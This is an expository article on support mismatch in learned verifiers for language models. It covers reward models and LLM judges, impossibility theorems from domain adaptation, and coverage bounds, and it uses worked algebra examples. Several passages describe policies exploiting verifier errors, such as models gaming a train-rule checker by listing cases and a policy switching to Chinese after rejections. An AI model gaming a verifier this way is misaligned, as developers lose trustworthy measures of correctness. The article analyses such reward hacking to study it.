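# Support mismatch: why a learned verifier has no guarantee on outputs unlike its training data

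## A policy, its verifier and the outputs the verifier was trained on

Support mismatch arises when a machine learning model must make predictions on kinds of input that its training distribution never produces. It now matters in practice for language models because developers routinely train one model to score well with another. The scoring model, a learned verifier, gets its standard of correctness from a finite set of labelled outputs. The model it scores keeps changing, and may start to solve problems in ways, or write in formats, that the set does not contain. The verifier still scores these outputs, although no label bears directly on them.

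### The loop

The policy is the model that produces outputs, and developers train or select it to score well. An output is a response to a particular prompt, so the same text can be right for one problem and wrong for another. The verifier is whatever scores or accepts outputs. Some verifiers are fixed programs, such as a script that compares a final answer with an answer key. Others are learned, which means that developers fit them to labelled examples. Learned verifiers include reward models, which give each response a numerical score, and language models that act as judges. The true label of an output is whether it meets the intended task, regardless of the verifier's result.

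*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a system to write proofs. The team started with 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The team then trained a verifier to predict these scores, with a higher reward the closer it came to the expert's score. That verifier supplied the reward for training a proof generator, which is the policy here. As the generator improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single attempt, so the team labelled new proofs and retrained the verifier. In the last two rounds, an automated procedure completely replaced the human labellers. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and checked the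 faults the verifier reported.

A cheaper pipeline omits the return trip. It fits the verifier once and leaves it alone while the policy moves.

Developers can also use a verifier without training the policy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes best-of-N selection as the most prevalent strategy of this kind. The policy writes N solutions to one question, and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. This selection still favours solutions that the verifier overrates.

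How much support mismatch matters depends on where the candidates come from. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, contrasts using a verifier to filter a fixed collection with using it to supply a training reward. The verifier's mistakes average out over a fixed collection, because the candidates were not selected to exploit them. Training searches for candidates with high scores, so one rare region that the verifier wrongly rates highly can make the score unusable. Best-of-N is close to filtering when N is small and becomes more like a search as N grows.

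### Source, target and support

The source distribution is the distribution of outputs that developers trained the verifier on. The target distribution is the distribution of outputs the verifier must now judge, which here come from the current policy. The two may be nearly the same at first, since developers often collect the labelled outputs from the policy itself or a closely related model, but they diverge as training changes the policy.

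The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. Support mismatch, strictly speaking, means that the target distribution puts some probability where the source distribution puts none. Exact zeros are uncommon with language models, which usually give some minute probability to almost any string. A small enough probability has much the same effect, though. If a certain style of solution makes up one in a million source outputs, a training set of 10,000 will contain no example of it about 99 times in 100. A novel output is therefore one in a region to which the source distribution gives zero or negligible probability. (Outputs that are rare in the training data without being absent allow a finer treatment through density ratios, which measure how many times more probable an output is under the target than under the source.)

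Whether an output is correct does not depend on which model wrote it, or when. When the distribution of outputs changes but the true label of each output stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the movement of an optimized policy away from its labelled data as "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". In concept shift, by contrast, the rule for what counts as right changes, as it would if a school stopped accepting correct answers without written reasoning. The difficulties described below arise even though the rule never changes.

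*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models the same situation with three groups of outputs: correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) The model assumes that the verifier is fixed and accepts every correct output. Training therefore never moves an output from one group to another; it changes only the probability that the policy gives to each group. Suppose a policy starts at 50% correct, 10% wrong but accepted and 40% rejected, and ends at 40%, 35% and 25%. Its average reward is its acceptance rate, the sum of the first two groups, so the reward rises from 60% to 75% even though the share of correct outputs falls by ten percentage points.

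### An example: algebra and lists

Suppose a company trains a verifier on labelled solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions all use algebra, some correctly and some with common mistakes such as a dropped sign or a wrong factor. One problem asks for every positive whole number x for which x² + 21 = 10x. The algebraic solution rearranges this to x² − 10x + 21 = 0, factors it as (x − 3)(x − 7) = 0, and gets x = 3 or x = 7.

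The company now trains a policy against the verifier, and the policy eventually starts to answer by listing cases. It checks x = 1 through 9, finds that only 3 and 7 work, and adds that from 10 upwards x² alone is at least 10x, so the left side is always too large. This solution is correct and complete, but the verifier's training data contained none like it.

Different models can approach the same problem in different ways. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, compare three models on a puzzle that gives the pairwise sums of five unknown numbers and asks for the largest number. GPT-4o analysed and calculated, a large Qwen model solved equations, and a small Qwen model could only enumerate and got the answer wrong. Zhu and colleagues argue that a verifier trained on one model's steps is therefore outside its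 training distribution when it guides another model. They distinguish this problem from that of unfamiliar questions, which a verifier can face even when the policy has not changed. The single puzzle illustrates the difference in style but does not measure how many errors that difference causes.

### What can be new about an output

An output can be unlike the training data in several distinct ways. It may use a new strategy, put an old strategy in a new format, or contain a new kind of mistake. Outputs for the algebra problem could differ in any of these ways.

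| Output for x² + 21 = 10x | What is new | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Factors the equation and answers 3 and 7 | Nothing | Right |
| Same factoring, set out as a table with the answer {3, 7} at the top | Format | Right |
| Tries 1 to 9, rules out larger numbers, answers 3 and 7 | Strategy | Right |
| Factors the equation, divides both sides by x − 3, answers 7 only | Mistake | Wrong |
| Tries 1 to 5, stops, answers 3 only | Strategy and mistake | Wrong |

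A change of format can affect a learned verifier's judgment even when the mathematics stays the same, because the layout is part of its input. Hand-written matching rules also struggle with equivalent answers written differently. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of verifiers for mathematical answers, gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

A new strategy is a harder test because the verifier has to judge correctness from different evidence. It can check an algebraic solution line by line, by testing whether each equation follows from the one before. When the solution is a list of cases, the lines don't follow from one another, and the verifier has to check whether the list is complete.

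That is why new strategies tend to bring new mistakes. Every line of the list that stops at 5 is true, but the list is wrong because lines are missing, and a training set full of dropped signs doesn't teach a verifier to look for missing lines.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes models that adopted a wrong strategy for a reasoning task. The task describes a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asks for a general rule that tells them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Models trained with automatic rewards often listed the eastbound trains instead of looking for a rule. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the output labelled each train in the example correctly. In some cases the model wrote its list in the syntax of a rule, but named individual cars where a property such as colour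 should have been. Such an output can look like an ordinary rule even though its strategy is new, so resemblance to the training data is an unsafe guide to whether an output is novel. The checker in this study was a fixed program with no training distribution, so the study shows what a policy can produce but not how a learned verifier would have scored it.

### Why held-out accuracy does not carry over

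The usual way to check a learned verifier is to set aside some labelled outputs, train on the rest, and count the errors on the part set aside. Behind this practice stands a real theorem. A guarantee, in the sense used in learning theory, is a bound on error that holds for every problem in a stated class, with a stated probability over the training sample. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prove one for verifiers of step-by-step reasoning. Let H be a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and let D be any distribution over problems and solutions. Draw

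m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

labelled solutions from D, and choose any candidate that makes no error on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier has an error rate of at most ε on new solutions from D.

The proof starts with a candidate whose error rate is at least ε. It classifies one random labelled solution correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them classifies all m correctly is below |H| · e^(−εm), and the formula for m makes this bound equal to δ. For a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, 369 labelled solutions are enough.

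The proof requires the training sample and the new solutions to come from the same distribution, D. The sample can rule out a bad candidate verifier only if it includes solutions which that verifier misjudges. Balcan and colleagues point out that ordinary use easily breaks the same-distribution condition. A model that learns from the verifier that its fifth step is wrong will replace the step and keep trying until a solution passes. The theorem no longer covers that solution, because the model has queried the verifier many times and its new attempts may lie outside D.

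Suppose that in the algebra example one verifier accepts any solution in which it finds no false line, and another accepts any solution that reaches a correct factored equation and reads off all the roots. Both agree with the human labels on every algebraic solution with the usual mistakes, so both score 1,000 out of 1,000 on a held-out set of these solutions. When given the lists, the first verifier accepts both the complete list and the one that stops at 5, while the second rejects both. Each is right about one list and wrong about the other, and the company cannot tell from the perfect algebra score which verifier it has built. The same reasoning leads to the general result that no learner can be guaranteed accurate on inputs that have zero probability under its training distribution.

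Held-out accuracy can still be evidence about new outputs if there is some reason to think that they resemble the old ones, and sometimes they do. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested a verifier that scores individual reasoning steps on 224 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the pre-training data. The verifier still selected good solutions, and tolerated "a modest amount of distribution shift". New questions are a milder change than a policy that has been trained for weeks to get high scores. Wan and colleagues give an example in the other direction, in which the developers of a robot simulator scored one verifier on real and generated video of the same tasks. Its accuracy differed by eight points, which they attributed to visual artefacts in the generated clips.

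### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can fail on a novel output by accepting it when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of right outputs that it rejects. A single accuracy figure does not separate the two kinds of error. If nine in ten of the policy's lists are complete, a verifier that accepts every list is 90% accurate but catches none of the incomplete ones.

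The two kinds of mistake also harm training differently. An accepted error, a wrong output that the verifier accepts, earns a reward, so the policy becomes more likely to produce it again. A wrongly rejected output earns nothing, so the policy may stop using a good method before anyone notices it. Rejections can also push the policy toward new kinds of output. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

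Some verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and others by accepting wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers for mathematics are right at least 99% of the time when they accept, but miss between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, and on general science questions they miss 42% to 65%. Language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers instead, and some have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. But *VerifyBench* (2025), which compares verifiers with expert labels across several fields, finds that models specially trained as verifiers are precise but miss correct answers and have trouble when those answers are expressed in different ways. So one can't assume that a learned verifier will reject unfamiliar outputs.

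Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy on a fixed set is not enough, because a verifier's errors shift as the policy changes. They cite measured losses of accuracy during training for learned verifiers, but call the claim a hypothesis for checkers that compare an output with a reference answer. That hypothesis rests mainly on one study, done outside reinforcement learning, of a verifier that had no reference answers. In that study, the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger.

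This leaves the mathematical question of what anyone can guarantee about a verifier's errors on outputs unlike its training data, and under which assumptions. It also leaves the empirical question of how often the verifier misjudges such outputs when a real policy produces them, and whether it rates them too high or too low.

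## The theorems: why no learner can be guaranteed accurate where it has no data

In the algebra example, two verifiers scored perfectly on held-out solutions but disagreed about every list of cases. The general result comes from fixing the verifier and varying the true labels instead. For any verifier a learner produces, some assignment of true labels to the new outputs is consistent with the training data and makes the verifier wrong about at least half of those outputs.

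### Two worlds with identical training data

Let P be the source distribution and Q the target distribution, and let N be a region of outputs with P(N) = 0 and Q(N) > 0. In the example, N is the set of solutions that list cases. Let A and B be two worlds in which every possible output has a true label, either right or wrong. Each output outside N has the same label in both worlds, and each output in N has opposite labels in the two worlds.

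A learner is any procedure that takes labelled outputs and returns a verifier. Draw m outputs from P and attach their true labels. With probability 1 none of them lies in N, so they carry the same labels in both worlds. The learner therefore receives the same data in A as in B and returns the same verifier V. (If the learner uses random numbers, suppose that it uses the same ones in both worlds.)

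Take any output in N. V either accepts it or rejects it, and exactly one of the two worlds makes that verdict wrong. Write e_A for the probability, under Q, of drawing an output in N that V misjudges in world A, and e_B for the same probability in world B. Then

e_A + e_B = Q(N).

Two numbers with this sum cannot both be less than Q(N)/2, so V's error is at least Q(N)/2 in at least one world.

Which world has the larger error may depend on the training sample. But for every sample, e_A or e_B is at least Q(N)/2, and samples have the same distribution in both worlds. So in at least one of the worlds, the error is at least Q(N)/2 with probability at least 1/2 over the samples, and we can identify that world before drawing any data.

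Suppose lists make up 40% of the policy's outputs, so Q(N) = 0.4, and every list is right in world A and wrong in world B. In either world, the number of lists the verifier misjudges then depends only on how many it accepts.

| Share of lists accepted | Correct lists rejected, world A | Wrong lists accepted, world B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% of outputs | 40% of outputs |
| Three quarters | 10% | 30% |
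| Half | 20% | 20% |
| None | 40% | 0% |

A coin toss has a worst-case error of 20%, and no training method can guarantee a lower error across both worlds, whether it has a thousand labelled algebraic solutions or a billion. The last row shows that a verifier can avoid accepting incorrect new outputs by rejecting every new output, but in world A this means rejecting 40% of everything the policy writes, all of it correct.

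Unlabelled samples of the policy's new outputs do not help the learner, because their distribution, Q, is the same in both worlds. They can show that the policy has started to list cases, and how often, but they contain no information about which lists are right.

### An upper bound with two conditions

Domain adaptation is the problem of learning from one distribution and predicting on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an upper bound on the target error that shows what a guarantee needs. Let H be the set of verifiers the learner can choose from. The bound uses two quantities.

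The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single candidate in H achieves. A low joint error means that some candidate does well on both distributions, though the learner may not find it.

The HΔH-divergence, d, measures how different the two distributions look to the candidates in H. For each pair of candidates, compute the probability that they disagree about a source output and the probability that they disagree about a target output. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs. For every candidate h in H,

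target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ.

The proof compares h with h*, the candidate with the lowest joint error. If h misclassifies a target output, then either h* misclassifies it too or the two disagree about it. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most d/2. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the source and target errors of h* sum to λ.

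In the algebra example, suppose H contains only two verifiers, one that checks for false lines and one that checks for a correct factored equation. They never disagree on source outputs and always disagree on lists. Lists make up 40% of target outputs, so d/2 is 0.4. If nine lists in ten are complete and both verifiers are perfect on algebra, the false-line verifier has a target error of 4% and the factored-equation verifier 36%. The joint error is 4%, and the bound is 44% for both verifiers, which is true of each but does not help the company choose between them.

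Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled outputs by training a classifier to tell source outputs from target outputs. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence. The finite-sample version of the bound has an extra term, which shrinks as the samples grow. The joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the true labels of target outputs. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) notes that measuring such a term usually requires some target labels. The bound covers a verifier that developers train on the source and then use unchanged. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, describes such results as an answer to the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?"

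The bound is consistent with the two-worlds argument because its two conditions cannot both hold in both worlds. Let λ_A and λ_B be the joint errors in worlds A and B, and take the best joint candidate in each world. On N the two worlds have opposite labels, so these candidates must disagree there unless one of them is wrong in its own world. On the source the labels are the same, so the candidates can disagree only where one of them is wrong. It follows that

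d/2 + λ_A + λ_B ≥ Q(N).

With Q(N) = 0.4 and a divergence term of only 0.05, the two joint errors add up to at least 0.35, so one of them is at least 0.175, but we cannot tell which from the unlabelled data.

### The two impossibility theorems

The upper bound does not assume covariate shift, that is, fixed true labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that adding this assumption would not make either of the other two conditions unnecessary. The learner in these theorems receives m labelled source outputs and n unlabelled target outputs, and may return any verifier, in H or not.

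Their theorem on joint error states that covariate shift and a low joint error together do not guarantee a low target error. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes m and n, some labelling of the outputs satisfies covariate shift and has a joint error of at most ε, yet with probability at least 1/2 over the samples, the learner's verifier has a target error of at least 1/2. The theorem needs a mild condition on H. On some set of outputs, the candidates' accepted sets must be nested inside one another, with more than two different sets among them. Verifiers that accept everything on one side of an adjustable threshold meet this condition.

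Their theorem on divergence shows that covariate shift and similar input distributions are not enough to guarantee accuracy. It assumes an HΔH-divergence of at most ε instead of a low joint error, but otherwise has the same form, and it again concludes that the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Here H must have a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible outputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of outputs that the candidates in H can label in every possible way. If there are infinitely many outputs, any H with a finite VC dimension qualifies.

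Both theorems fix the distributions first, then the learner, and then a labelling on which that learner fails. Both proofs place the whole target distribution where the source has no probability, so Q(N) is 1 and the lower bound of Q(N)/2 from the two-worlds argument becomes 1/2.

### Interleaved points

The construction for the divergence theorem places outputs on a line from 0 to 1. Each candidate verifier has a threshold t, and accepts every output below t and rejects the rest. Take twelve points, starting at 0, with a gap of ξ = 2/23 between neighbours. The target distribution is uniform on 0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on up to 10ξ, and all six of these outputs are right. The source distribution is uniform on ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on up to 11ξ, and all six of these are wrong. No point belongs to both groups, so covariate shift holds. (Redko and colleagues describe the example the same way in their text,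 but the accompanying figure exchanges source and target.)

Two threshold verifiers disagree exactly on the outputs between their thresholds. Because source and target points alternate, the numbers of each in that interval differ by at most one. The probabilities of disagreement under the two distributions therefore differ by at most 1/6, which is d/2. With more points, this difference shrinks toward zero, and the two distributions become almost indistinguishable by threshold verifiers.

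No threshold does well on both groups, though. A threshold just above 0 correctly rejects all six source points but wrongly rejects five of the six target points, for a combined error of 5/6. Moving the threshold to the right wrongly accepts another source point before it accepts each additional target point, so the combined error never falls below 5/6. (The paper gives d = ξ and λ = 1 − ξ, which have the correct limits as the spacing shrinks but are not exact; by its own definitions, d is 1/3 and λ is 5/6 here.) A learner that picks t = 0 makes no error on the source but misjudges every target point. Its target error of 1 equals the upper bound, 0 + 1/6 + 5/6.

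Leaving the target labels open turns the example into a theorem. They might all be "right", as above, or all "wrong", like those of the source points. The learner has the same data in both cases, so its errors in the two cases sum to 1.

For a learned verifier, this example corresponds to a policy that changes the substance of its solutions but not their length, layout or tone. If the candidate verifiers use only those surface features, a comparison based on their disagreements will show almost no shift, even if every new solution has the opposite true label from the old ones.

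### Reweighting can rescue a verifier or ruin it

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled outputs from the current policy. They can use these to reweight the training data, giving more weight to labelled source outputs that resemble them and less to the others. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct two tasks with the same training data and show that this reweighting is exactly right for one task and exactly wrong for the other.

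In another example with threshold verifiers, the source is uniform from 0 to 1 and the target is uniform from 0.9 to 1. Outputs between 0.7 and 0.9 are wrong, and all others are right. Ordinary training sets t = 0.7, which misjudges only the top 10% of source outputs, whereas t = 1 would misjudge the 20% between 0.7 and 0.9. The verifier then rejects every target output, although all of them are right. Reweighting moves all the weight to the labelled outputs above 0.9, so training sets t = 1 and the verifier accepts every target output.

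| True label of all target outputs | Target error, ordinary training | Target error, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong | 0% | 100% |

Both rows have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, so the learner has no basis for deciding whether to reweight.

As described so far, the row with wrong target outputs violates covariate shift, because the source labels on the same stretch are right. The proof of the joint-error theorem fixes this by putting the source on the odd points and the target on the even points between 0.9 and 1, so that each output has only one label. If the target outputs are right, the threshold t = 1 has a combined error of 20%, all of it on the source. If they are wrong, t = 0.7 has a combined error of 10%. The joint error is therefore at most 0.2 in either case, and making the stretch narrower than 0.1 makes it arbitrarily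 small. The divergence term d/2 is 0.9, because the whole target lies on a stretch that contains a tenth of the source.

The usual form of reweighting multiplies each source example by its density ratio. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that such methods do not apply when the source does not cover the target. In the interleaved version, every target point has source probability zero, so there is no source example to multiply. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues analyse a different form of reweighting, which chooses weights that minimize the HΔH-divergence. This method can still run, but the training data cannot show whether its answer is right.

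The covariate shift assumption usually holds for verifiers, but the theorems show that it cannot replace either a low joint error or a small divergence. When both of those conditions hold, the upper bound applies without assuming covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when the two distributions overlap, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible outputs grows.

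### Does the argument prove too much?

The two-worlds proof uses no facts about mathematics, policies or language models. It would also apply to someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far, since there is a possible world that matches every past morning and differs on the next one. Yet people and machines do predict successfully from experience, so an argument that seems to rule this out may be too general to be informative about verifiers.

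*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) traces this objection from David Hume to Nelson Goodman, whose riddle uses an invented colour word. Let "grue" mean green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "emeralds are green". Goodman argued that preferring "green" for its simplicity does not resolve the riddle, because simplicity depends on the vocabulary. We need an arbitrary date to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, green thereafter) would need one to define "green".

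Aaronson and colleagues give a machine learning version. Suppose that a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. Two rules fit this data perfectly. The first is to recognize the animal, and the second is to recognize the animal and then reverse the answer if that pixel is yellow. The rules give opposite answers on every new photograph in which the pixel is yellow. The classical theorems give no reason why a practical system would not learn the second rule, although nobody expects one to.

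David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem is a related result about averages. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) restates Wolpert's 1996 result as the claim that every algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set if all labellings are equally likely. For example, suppose a verifier judges three unseen outputs, which have eight possible labellings. Whatever verdicts it gives, one labelling makes them all correct, three labellings make one verdict wrong, three make two wrong, and one makes all three wrong. The average is 1.5 errors, the same as for coin tosses.

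These results rule out guarantees without assumptions, but they leave success possible. No guarantee that covers both world A and world B can have a bound below Q(N)/2. If an assumption excludes one of the worlds, the proof no longer applies. Someone who expects the sun to rise relies on such an assumption and may well be right, but past mornings do not prove the assumption. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) likewise states that target accuracy cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions, and that well-chosen assumptions can make useful guarantees possible. Wolpert's averaging depends on treating the labels of unseen inputs as independent of the labels already seen, whereas assumptions such as smoothness or symmetry link the two.

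*Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for learning holomorphic functions well beyond the region that contains the training data, given an estimate of where the test inputs lie. The values of a holomorphic function on a small region determine its values throughout a connected domain. So if the correct functions in worlds A and B were both holomorphic, they could not agree on the training region and differ elsewhere. The theorem does not transfer to verifiers, because a verdict of right or wrong jumps between two values, but it shows that a guarantee is sometimes possible in a region with no data.

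Assuming that the true rule for correctness is simple, or belongs to a small set of candidates, does not by itself guarantee that a verifier will be accurate outside its training data. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study learners that receive every label in a finite training region and must then recover the rule everywhere. They prove that for any class of more than two rules over infinitely many inputs, however large the training region, some division into training and test inputs makes the learner fail for some rule in the class.

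Three rules are enough because there are only two possible verdicts, so at least two of the rules agree on any input. Three rules form only three pairs, so with infinitely many inputs, at least one pair must agree on infinitely many of them. No training set drawn from those inputs, however large, can distinguish the two rules, even though they differ elsewhere. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee depends on both the class of rules and how the data is revealed. Simplicity helps only if a rule's verdicts on observed inputs also constrain its verdicts on unobserved ones.

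The proof also applies to mathematics, even though a correct solution, such as the list that checks 1 to 9 and rules out larger numbers, could not have been wrong. The proof needs only that the claimed guarantee covers both the true labelling and the false one, and a purely statistical guarantee like the one for held-out accuracy covers any labelling that some candidate verifier fits. Arithmetic can exclude the false labelling, but that knowledge does not come from the labelled sample. It is legitimate to use it, but the assurance then comes from the arithmetic and from some reason to think that the verifier applies it.

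### Worst cases and actual error rates

The 1/2 in the theorems is a limit on what anyone can guarantee, not a forecast of how a verifier will perform. The labelling that defeats a learner is chosen after the learner, to make its verdicts wrong. In practice the true labels are already fixed, and they have no tendency to be the opposite of a verifier's verdicts. The probability of at least 1/2 likewise refers to draws of the training sample under the labelling chosen to defeat the learner, not to the share of verifiers that fail.

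The upper bound can also be far higher than the error seen in practice. In the photographs with the yellow pixel, the animal rule and the reversing rule agree on every training image and disagree on every test image, so the divergence takes its largest possible value. The bound then allows an error of 100%, on a task that Aaronson and colleagues use because no one expects failure. They point out that the two distributions differ only in a feature that does not matter to the answer, and that the divergence does not account for this.

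Several rules can fit the same training data, and what happens off the training distribution depends on which one the learning algorithm prefers. Zhao illustrates this with addition modulo 5, where results of 5 or more wrap around, starting again from 0. A network might train on the sums 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table fits these examples but has no answer for 2 + 4, while the addition rule also fits them and gives 1. Networks trained on such tasks sometimes fit the training examples early but do badly on the rest for a long time before they start applying the rule, a pattern called grokking. This is an easier test than a policy's change of strategy, because the missing sums are a random part of one finite table. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) suggests that a learner biased toward simple solutions may handle test inputs that never occur in training by combining facts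 it has learned separately.

A language model judge also has information from outside its labelled examples. Its pre-training text probably includes textbooks that explain when a proof by cases is complete. A world in which the opposite held would contain different textbooks, so the two worlds would no longer produce the same data. For such a verifier, the proof applies only to outputs that neither the labels nor the pre-training text provides any information about. This set may be much smaller than the set of outputs missing from the labelled sample, but the theorems provide no way to measure how much smaller.

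They also do not determine the direction of the errors. With Q(N) = 0.4, a verifier that is perfect on algebraic solutions could have an overall accuracy from 60% to 100%, and on lists it could accept wrong solutions, reject correct ones, or do both.

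## When new outputs are rare in the training data but not absent

The impossibility theorems require a region where the source distribution has probability exactly zero. One can object that a language model has no such region, because it computes a positive probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Common sampling settings do create exact zeros by discarding the least likely tokens, but developers can turn those settings off.

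However, a tiny probability of new outputs does not help a learner if none appear in its training sample. Let N be a region of new outputs, and suppose that P(N) is small instead of zero. A sample of m labelled outputs misses N entirely with probability (1 − P(N))^m. When that happens, the learner has the same data in the two worlds that give N opposite labels. So in at least one of those worlds, the verifier's error is at least Q(N)/2 with probability at least (1 − P(N))^m / 2. If P(N) is one in a million and m is 10,000, the lower bound on this probability is 0.495, against 0.5 when P(N) is zero. With ten million labelled outputs, the bound falls below one in 10,000. A guarantee is therefore possible when P(N) is positive, but its strength depends on how much more common the new outputs have become and how many labels the developers can afford.

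### Three bounds on the target error

Let A be the set of outputs that a finished verifier misjudges. P(A) is its source error, which a held-out test estimates, and Q(A) is its target error. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) defines a "weak modulus of transfer", which is roughly the largest target error of any candidate whose source error is at most ε. Bounding this quantity requires a measure of coverage, which is how well the source distribution represents the target. Three common measures all use the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

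The simplest is the maximum density ratio, C. No output in A is more than C times as probable under the target as under the source, so

Q(A) ≤ C · P(A).

The χ² divergence is the variance of w over source outputs. Since w averages 1 there, χ² is the average of (w − 1)². The difference Q(A) − P(A) equals the covariance, over source outputs, between w and an indicator that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the indicator has variance P(A)(1 − P(A)). Therefore

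Q(A) ≤ P(A) + √(χ² · P(A)(1 − P(A))).

The KL divergence is the average of log w over target outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Merging all outputs into two groups, A and the rest, cannot increase it. Writing p for P(A) and q for Q(A), this means that

KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The terms q log q and (1 − q) log(1 − q) add up to at least −log 2, and −(1 − q) log(1 − p) is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives

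Q(A) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/P(A)).

Suppose the verifier misjudges 1% of source outputs. A maximum ratio of 10 allows a target error of up to 10%, a χ² of 10 allows about 32%, and a KL of 2 nats allows about 58%. At a KL of 10 nats, the formula exceeds 1 and so gives no bound. A better formula would not help, because a policy that moves all its probability onto the misjudged outputs, keeping their relative frequencies the same, has a KL of only log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

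The bounds also differ in how much a more accurate verifier improves them.

| Source error P(A) | Target error allowed by C = 10 | By χ² = 10 | By KL = 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 29% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.32% | 19% |

Making the verifier a hundred times as accurate on the source divides the first bound by a hundred and the second by about ten. The first such improvement only halves the KL bound, and the next reduces it by a third. Developers often report KL to describe how far a policy has moved, but a small KL is the weakest of the three assumptions. A maximum ratio of C implies that χ² is at most C − 1, and a bound on χ² implies a bound on KL, because KL is at most log(1 + χ²). Neither implication holds in reverse.

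The χ² bound is exact for a policy that raises the probability of every output in A by the same factor and lowers all other probabilities by a second factor. The KL formula is nearly exact at 2 nats, where the true maximum is 58.1% and the formula gives 58.5%. It is loose for small shifts. At a KL of zero the two distributions are identical, but the formula still allows an error of 15%.

Ben-David points out that the ratio bound is useful only if the source error can be made small, and the same is true of the other two bounds. If the verifier's source error cannot get below 1%, perhaps because the human labels are inconsistent, a maximum ratio of 100 is enough to raise the ratio bound to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

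### Small changes in long outputs

A language model's probability for an output is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the density ratio for an output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1.05 times as likely under the policy as under the source, the ratio for the whole output is 1.05^1000, or about 1.5 × 10²¹. A bound that multiplies the source error by this number is too large to be useful.

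Averages of the probability ratio over outputs can be far smaller than its maximum. In a simplified model, each output is a series of 1,000 independent choices between two tokens. The source picks the first token 40% of the time and the policy picks it 42% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. An output that uses the first token every time has the enormous ratio above, but such outputs are very rare. The KL divergence is only 0.83 nats and χ² is about 4.3. With a source error of 1%, the KL bound allows a target error of 33% and the χ² bound allows 22%.

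This advantage disappears with a somewhat larger change. If the policy picks the first token 45% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 5.1 nats and χ² to about 32,000, and neither gives a bound at a source error of 1%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* makes the general point that two distributions are less likely to overlap as the inputs gain dimensions, because more features, including ones irrelevant to the label, can distinguish the two.

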